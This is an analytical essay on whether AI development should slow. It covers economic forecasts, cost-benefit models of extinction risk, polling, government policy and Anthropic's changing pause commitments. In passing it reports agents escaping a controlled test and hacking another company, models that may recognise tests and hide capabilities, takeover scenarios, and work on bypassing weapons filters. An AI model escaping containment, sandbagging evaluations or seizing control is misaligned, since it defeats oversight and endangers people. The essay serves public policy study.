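Waymo's safety gains mostly don't depend on the next general-purpose model. Its system already crashes less than human drivers do, and more people would benefit if it ran in more places and handled construction zones properly. Rentosertib doesn't need a stronger model either, but still has to be tested in patients, which takes time. A badly designed limit on AI development could still delay this work, for example by restricting every large purchase of chips regardless of their purpose.

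A slowdown also wouldn't change Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate, because it is based on what AI could already do when he made it. The forecast in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* depends partly on future improvements. It puts the gain over the decade at 20% if models keep improving. The same method gives about 14% if they improve at half the speed, with time per task falling by 4% a year, and about 9% if they stop improving. These last two figures share the problems of the original forecast, but they suggest that slowing development would sacrifice much less of the gain than a permanent halt, even on a fairly optimistic view of AI.

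The two studies of programmers differ on this. A study by He and colleagues found that developers gained more the longer they used AI, and that AI users' output did not clearly jump after any of the three major model releases in the period. This suggests much of the benefit comes from people learning to use the tools they have. But Demirer and colleagues found that each new generation of tools added to the gain, from 40% more commits with autocomplete to 180% more with agents that work alone, and that the effects followed the timing of major launches. Both could be right, because a slightly better model may make little difference at one company within a few months, while a new kind of tool, which needs a much better model, makes a large one.

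Current models could also provide much more benefit than they do now. Korinek told NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if "nobody uses it". Fortune reports that many businesses still used AI only minimally in early 2026, while a small group of heavy users handed it whole processes. Helping the minimal users catch up with the heavy users would raise productivity without any new models.

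The gains that depend on more capable frontier models are mainly the biggest ones. Explosive growth requires AI that can replace workers across most of the economy, and today's models can't do that. Amodei's medical forecast probably needs better models too, though a slowdown would affect it less if medicine is held back by clinical trials rather than a lack of ideas. Gains like OpenAI's protein designs depend only partly on such models. General models did work that used to need specialised ones, but specialised models helped to supply and choose the designs, and researchers could keep improving the specialised models during a slowdown.

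The economic cost of a delay therefore depends heavily on the growth forecast. If AI made the economy grow by 15% a year, a one-year delay would leave it about 13% smaller at any given date than it would be without the delay. In Anthropic's modest scenario, where AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, the same delay would leave it less than 0.5% smaller. People who expect the faster growth have a far stronger economic reason to keep developing AI, and they are common in the companies that decide how fast to develop it.

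## Can the expected gains justify accepting the risk?

Someone who expects enormous gains from AI still has to decide how large a chance of it killing everyone they would accept to get them. The economist Charles Jones treats this as an ordinary cost-benefit problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his model, the acceptable risk often depends less on how fast AI makes the economy grow than on how much fairly rich people would benefit from more money, and on whether AI would help people live longer.

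### How much risk would a society accept?

Suppose that AI kills everyone with probability d, and otherwise makes life permanently better. Count extinction as worth zero, and write V(with) for the value of the future if AI succeeds and V(without) for its value if nobody builds it. Taking the gamble is worthwhile if

(1 − d) × V(with) ≥ V(without),

so the largest acceptable risk is

1 − V(without) / V(with).

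If AI made the future twice as valuable, a society could accept a risk of up to 50%. If it made the future 10% more valuable, the limit would be about 9%.

American policymakers' usual figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times Jones's figure for average annual consumption per person. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption does a person equal good. With today's consumption set at 1, the value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(consumption). If AI raises consumption to 10, that value rises from 6 to 8.3, and the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

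Many economists think extra consumption loses its value faster than that. A curvature parameter, which is 1 for logarithmic utility, describes how fast. When it is 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/consumption. The same tenfold rise takes this from 6 to only 6.9, and the acceptable risk falls to 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%. A year can never be worth more than 7, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 14%. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which adds little to life, while its owner would lose everything by dying.

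These figures only illustrate the method, since they assume that people get all of the gain at once and that without AI nobody would ever get richer. In Jones's own calculations, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest acceptable risk in three cases.

| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
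|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, a belief in explosive growth does little to justify the risk. Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk by about two percentage points at most. Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that when the curvature is above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing because they imply that a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

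The answer can also change abruptly with the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption a year, which is less than the 10% gain. With logarithmic utility, society should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. A 2% chance is equivalent to losing 12%, which is more than the gain, so society shouldn't start. Estimates of the real risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

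Longer lives make the biggest difference for anyone with a curvature above 1. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the risk of extinction. For a curvature of 3, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 25% even if AI brought no extra growth. This makes forecasts about medicine more important to the argument than forecasts about GDP.

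But Jones's model overstates the benefit of halving the death rate. It gives people the same chance of dying at every age, so halving that chance doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In reality, an adult's chance of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years of life. To add a century, AI would have to slow or reverse ageing.

The model also assumes that the gains and the danger arrive together. Jones later argued in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the bottlenecks that delay growth may not delay the danger, because an attacker might need only one weak point, such as a virology lab's computer system. If so, society could face much of the risk years before it gets most of the gains.

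### Bostrom's argument against a long delay

Jones compares using AI with not using it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch a superintelligent AI. Bostrom had long been one of the best-known writers on extinction risk from AI, but here he argues that even a high risk is often worth taking after a fairly short delay. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

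The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The limit would be 33% if it added only 20 years, and 17% if it only halved death rates, which would add eight years.

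Bostrom then supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. The best delay depends on the risk of launching today and on how fast the research lowers it.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years |
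| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If launching an AI carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die of other causes during that year. Four-fifths of them, or 2% of the population, would have survived the launch and could have lived for centuries. The benefit and harm of waiting are almost equal, so the best delay is eight months.

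That result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added 20 years of life instead, Bostrom's formula would give a best delay of nearly 11 years, because people who died while waiting would lose much less. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens the best delay. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it goes from zero to 29 years when people value each future year 3% less than the one before.

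Bostrom suggests moving quickly until developers have a system ready to launch, then pausing for some months or a few years, because safety research should go fastest once researchers can study the actual system they are worried about. The pause would come when a developer has the most to gain from going ahead, and Bostrom acknowledges that competition could leave little room for it.

### Whose lives count, and who gets to decide?

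Bostrom's calculation includes only people who are alive today. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, deaths during a delay are a much weaker reason to hurry, because new generations replace the people who die. The main reason is that something else might wipe out humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The delay that gives humanity the best chance of survival is then about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. Under the same assumptions about AI, the best delay was eight months when only existing people counted. But even from humanity's point of view, the best level of risk isn't always close to zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily turn out to be a rational gamble.

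In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to such objections by saying that the interests of existing people are only one part of a fuller moral view, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. A critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. That seems right, so government budgets can't justify leaving future generations out altogether.

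Counting future generations can also make a society accept more risk. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with a curvature of 3, because every later generation would also live longer. But this calculation compares AI with never having it. If waiting a few decades would make the same gains in lifespan possible at less risk, nearly all of those generations would still benefit, and there would be little reason to hurry for their sake.

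Another objection is that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, which AI developers have not done. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto and make most large projects impossible. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström instead asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

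Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that patients can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to work out the risks for them. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result without asking the people at risk.

People would also gain different amounts from AI. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of about 26% for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 6%. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

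All of this assumes that the people facing the risk would share in the gains. Extinction would kill everyone, but the money and the medicine might go mainly to people who own AI companies or live in rich countries. Someone whose income and lifespan stayed the same would have no reason to accept any risk. Bostrom's calculation leaves out a worse possibility, raised by one commenter on his paper, that a few powerful people get AI to obey them and use it to control everyone else permanently.

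### Would waiting make AI safer?

A delay lowers the risk from AI only if people use the time well. Nobody has a good measure of how fast safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so nobody knows which row of Bostrom's table applies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause by separating the danger of building more capable AI from the danger of living with the AI that already exists. A pause temporarily removes the first danger, but the second continues.

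Suppose safety research cuts the danger from existing AI by about 10% a month. A year-long pause then exposes people to about as much danger as seven months at the starting level. The pause is worth it if that year's research prevents more danger after development resumes than people faced during the pause. If the research achieves nothing, people face a full extra year of danger with no added protection.

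A pause could also make things worse. For example, Bostrom says development could move to less careful companies or countries, and chips and algorithms could improve during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. These problems are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. The models are also easy to get wrong. Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), and later found a mistake in the code. In the corrected version, pauses were worthwhile in some cases.

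Waiting can be valuable even if it doesn't make AI any safer, because people may learn how dangerous AI is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, which is below the 13% limit from the earlier example with a curvature of 2, so going ahead looks worthwhile. But a society that could find out the true risk first would go ahead only if the risk was 1%. At Jones's discount rate of 2% a year, it could wait about 34 years for a reliable answer and still do better than by going ahead at once. If AI would also save many lives, the society should wait less time, because people AI could have saved would die during the delay.

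A society can choose to wait only before it launches AI, because nobody can undo an extinction. The rule for the largest acceptable risk compares launching AI now with never having it, so a society can satisfy the rule and still do better by waiting.

In one version of the model, Bostrom lets researchers learn about the risk by testing the system. They start with seven possible values for the risk, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%, and consider each equally likely. More dangerous systems fail the tests more often. If a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

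Real tests are probably much less informative than this. Häggström points out that testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. If a dangerous system can pass as easily as a safe one, waiting for more results is of little use, and the time would be better spent developing tests that such a system can't fool.

### Why a developer may want to go faster than society does

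In all of these models, one decision-maker weighs the gains and losses of everyone involved. In practice, companies make most of the decisions, and they don't bear most of the possible losses.

Suppose that launching a model a year early is worth $2 trillion to Americans but adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that they all die. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The extra risk therefore costs $3.4 trillion, and the country would be better off waiting. But a developer that keeps a tenth of the gain makes $200 billion. A catastrophe would wipe out the company too, but if the company is worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing it costs the owners only $1 billion.

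The owners and managers would die too, but at $10 million per life, a 0.1% risk of death costs each of them $10,000, which is very little to someone who stands to make millions from the launch. In Jones's model, rich people should value their lives more and be more careful, but Jones suggests in the slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. Binder also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. They will die within a few decades anyway, so they have more reason to hurry.

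Other people also get benefits that the developer can't charge for, worth $1.8 trillion in the example, and these offset some of the expected harm to them. If the extra risk were ten times smaller, the expected loss would be only $0.34 trillion, and society would also gain from the early launch. A developer might then move too slowly, because it would earn only a small part of what the launch was worth. Private incentives lead to too much speed when the expected harm to other people is larger than the benefit those people receive.

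Developers also tend to decide about one model at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction would be acceptable in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below half. Competition makes the problem worse, since a rival may launch even if a company waits. Jones describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in an interview with Gilson (2026).

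Governments often deal with an externality by making companies pay for the harm they cause. That doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than a developer owns. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that in most of the cases it considers, the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, or more than $310 billion, on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. The average across the paper's simulations is about 8%, although in around a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending wouldn't reduce it. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

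Jones's two results are compatible, because a risk can be small enough to accept and still be worth spending money to reduce. A chip tax would raise that money and probably slow development a little by making it more expensive. But a developer would pay the same tax whether it used a chip for dangerous or harmless work, so the tax would give it little reason to choose the safer project.

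## Do experts, officials and voters believe the warnings?

Some experts and officials think the danger from AI isn't real, is decades away, or is too small to outweigh the gains. Their disbelief may partly explain why the warnings changed so little. But several heads of AI companies say the risk is substantial, and most American voters say they would like AI to develop more slowly. Few of those voters treat the issue as a reason to choose one candidate over another.

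### What AI researchers think

Much of the debate still relies on a 2023 survey. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they had invited. They asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, giving a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

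The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers are very worried. Half of all respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

The response rate was 15%, so the results could be too high or too low, depending on whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply. The audience at the Harvard event that gave *Views on AI Existential Risk* its title answered a similar question before the speakers began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most.

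The survey also predates nearly all the models behind the 2026 warnings. A newer study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But language models learn from what people have written, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

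A researcher can accept the median estimate and still favour going ahead. In several versions of Jones's model, a 5% risk is worth taking, especially if AI would also help people live longer. The survey question also had no deadline, so some who answered 5% may have been thinking of a danger late in the century.

Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They don't all define "doom" the same way, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the paper lists Amodei at 10 to 25% and Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, at 10 to 30%. Both had the power to slow at least one developer, and disbelief can't explain why they didn't.

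### A takeover within three years, or a normal technology

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models from human feedback, later worked on AI safety for the US government, and joined OpenAI's board in 2026. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be about as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

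The same month, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). He also told Patel (2026) that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If a takeover would require such a system, the two figures imply that building one would carry about a 30% chance of a takeover that year. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

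Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against this outlook in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. After a better model is developed, companies still have to build products around it, and customers have to reorganise their work to use them. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. They argue that this delay gives people time to find problems and add safeguards, such as audits and limits on what an AI system may do without permission.

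They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure or theft at one of them could then do more damage. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents, for example by improving cybersecurity, which would be useful even if the worst predictions were wrong.

The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute them, because they expected models to improve faster than people could put them to use. The study by Demirer and colleagues, in which programmers wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software, fits their account well. The main weakness of that account is that an AI might be able to take over before it is widely adopted. Christiano told Patel that humans could still be unable to compete with or control an AI trained entirely inside a data centre. METR's concern about rogue deployments is similar, since those agents already work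 inside AI companies.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for AI secretly speeding up its own development. They disagreed about how likely these developments were in the near future, which matters a great deal for whether to slow down now.

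### From safety to opportunity

Governments at first treated the warnings as credible. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models in a declaration signed at Bletchley Park in England. The same year, the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that included testing for dangers such as biological weapons and models that could copy themselves. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test for such dangers.

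*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how governments' language about AI had changed by 2025. That February, France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit as the "AI Action Summit" and used it to announce huge investments. At the summit, the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The G7's statement on AI that June didn't contain the word "safety". Its main concerns were electricity supply and people and businesses missing out on AI.

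Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration, competition between countries, industry pressure, and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Trump's return to office can't be the whole reason, because France had changed course before the 2024 election. It had proposed extending Europe's AI law to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral.

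None of these causes is evidence that AI had become less dangerous. AI's benefits had become easier to see, and so had the disadvantages of falling behind. Some of the safety work also continued under the new names, and several of the institutes tested models for threats together. The speeches and statements of 2025 therefore show a change in priorities more clearly than a change in what officials believed about the danger.

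Safety returned to American politics in 2026, mostly as a voluntary matter for companies. In September, Trump rejected the developers' calls for a slowdown, but around the start of October he announced that several major developers had agreed to safety principles that included independent audits. The agreements set out no consequences for breaking them, and Congress had still not passed a bill to regulate AI, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump, were now both calling for federal action.

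### Most voters would like AI to slow down

In American polls from the autumn of 2026, respondents consistently favoured caution. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults. In the poll, 55% said a slowdown in AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Asked to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead.

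Support is higher still for specific rules. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 86% of adults in a Quinnipiac University poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Gallup found 80% support for a similar trade-off in 2025, so support was already high before the warnings of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters also opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But people can support slower development in a poll without giving anything up, and their answers don't show what they would sacrifice for it.

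### What they vote on

The November 2026 midterms were a better test. In an AP-NORC poll the month before, which let people name as many issues as they liked, 85% of adults counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

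Pollsters can also miss concern about AI by not asking about it. In August 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The economy came first with 22%. AI wasn't among the published answers, so anyone who named it could only have been counted under "other", which got 7%. Even if all of those answers had been about AI, it would have trailed far behind the economy.

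People worry more about AI's effect on jobs than about catastrophe. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters said AI threatened American workers, and 62% were worried that it could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

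Data centres had a much clearer effect on the elections. They were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. People complained about electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. In focus groups, some called the buildings "soulless" and said nobody worked in them.

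People can vote against a specific data centre in a local ballot, but no town council candidate can offer them protection from superintelligence. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks broader anxiety about AI still affects how people see data centres. If enough places refused data centres over electricity bills and noise, AI development could slow. But a developer that one town rejects can try another, and Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, pointed out that parts of the country want the investment.

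### Why people can believe a warning and still not act on it

Uncertainty gives officials an easy reason to wait for more evidence before they regulate. Expert estimates of the risk of extinction run from almost zero to almost certain, so a minister can find a respected scientist to support nearly any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past cases to check them against. That makes the low estimates unreliable too. Uncertainty can also be a reason to delay a launch until people know more, but in politics people usually ask for proof from whoever wants to restrict something.

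AI hasn't yet caused a disaster large enough for everyone to see. The nearest thing in 2026 was probably an incident OpenAI disclosed over the summer, in which its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But the increase from 36% in August is within the margin of error. Nobody knows how much a worse incident would change opinion.

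Suspicion of the people giving the warnings seems to have affected some officials more than the public. Kraus writes that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards in line with censorship under Joe Biden. Someone who believes this may dismiss a warning about extinction along with one about biased chatbots.

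The public distrusts AI companies too, but that seems to make people more willing to regulate them. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Persily thinks executives' warnings have added to people's anxieties about AI. Distrust of politicians is probably the larger obstacle. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% trust the Republicans more, while 39% trust neither party to do a good job. Neither party can therefore count on winning many votes by promising to slow AI down.

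## Why do developers who fear the risk keep building?

Dario Amodei thinks AI carries a substantial risk of disaster, yet Anthropic trains some of the world's strongest models. He says a careful company can do more good at the front of the field than outside it. Heads of other AI companies have said similar things. People can partly check the facts this argument depends on, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's record since 2023.

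### The argument for staying at the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out in roughly four steps the reasoning that led to the founding of Anthropic.

1. Other companies will build powerful AI even if a careful one refuses to.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends on how people build it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can develop safer methods, get rivals to copy them and help governments write good rules.
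4. A company that leaves the frontier loses much of this influence.

If all four are true, a company that fears AI may make everyone safer by building it. Amodei thinks developers' choices change the odds of disaster. He rejects the idea that they are rolling dice with fixed odds, which is roughly how Jones's model treats the risk.

The first step is probably true of any single company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each held the record score on Epoch's capabilities index, so if one of them stopped, the other two would very likely carry on. But they might slow down noticeably, which would give safety research more time. The claim is also weaker when several companies rely on it at once. If three developers each keep going because they expect the other two to, that shared expectation is largely why AI gets built "anyway".

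The second step would fail if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, because one built by a careful company would then be about as dangerous as any other. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic would have to notice in time. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic admitted in a filing to investors that it had previously recognised a speed-up in its own development only after it happened.

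Amodei qualifies the last step in a footnote, saying his strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, just less powerfully. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Anthropic had earlier commented that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled that episode better. The difference between the two positions matters because, if a company a few months behind the leader keeps most of its influence, it can slow down by a few months without losing much.

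### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause development and release if a model reached a stated danger level before adequate safeguards were in place. Once a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need filters to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

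The promise always had an exception for reckless competitors, and that exception grew over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the changes.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What could excuse it from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It lacks the safeguards for the next danger level | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
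| October 2024 | The same | A rival passes a danger level, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | It has a clear lead and can't show that the risk is contained, or all its close rivals are safe and it is less safe than they are | A rival with weak safeguards is close behind |

Many people thought the original promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

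Anthropic also made smaller changes. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse was more likely to come from users bypassing its filters. That may be right, but because Anthropic writes its own rules, it can relax them just before they become expensive to follow.

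Anthropic made a major revision to its safety policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put most of the demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic cited a collective-action problem. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

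Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post announcing the new version. The danger levels had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models came out before such studies could finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and a company might be unable to meet some of the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

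These are good reasons to think the old promise would have been hard to keep, but weaker reasons to give up on stopping. If a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous and can't protect it from theft, a cautious policy would treat both problems as reasons to delay. Anthropic's case for going ahead therefore depends mostly on what its rivals do.

Williams and Freund also note that a company has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would force it to pause. They see three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they acknowledge that a real pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning, and might have prompted governments to act. A published report that the risk is too high, from a company that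 continues anyway, would probably get less attention.

In place of the promise, Anthropic began publishing risk reports every three to six months. Its board and an independent trust must approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies are already creating. Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it doesn't promise to meet. Some have produced results. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that the company had completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, nearly three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself.

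### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force at the start of December 2026, now has its main promises to delay in an appendix. They cover "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. It must then be at least as safe as they are. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

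Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation people worry about most. In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this is a statement of intent that leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

The appendix soon became relevant. One way to cross the research threshold is for AI to help double the speed of progress, so that one year brings two years' normal progress. If models usually become nine times more effective in a year, they would have to become 81 times more effective (9 × 9). In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the speed-up was less than double. Zinner writes that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations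 leaned against that view.

On 10 November, less than nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model probably hadn't crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the appendix applied to any particular model. Even if it did, the record for the best model had changed hands within the previous two months, so Anthropic would have struggled to show that it had a clear lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company later paused the general release of new advanced models, but Amodei presented its new measures as voluntary.

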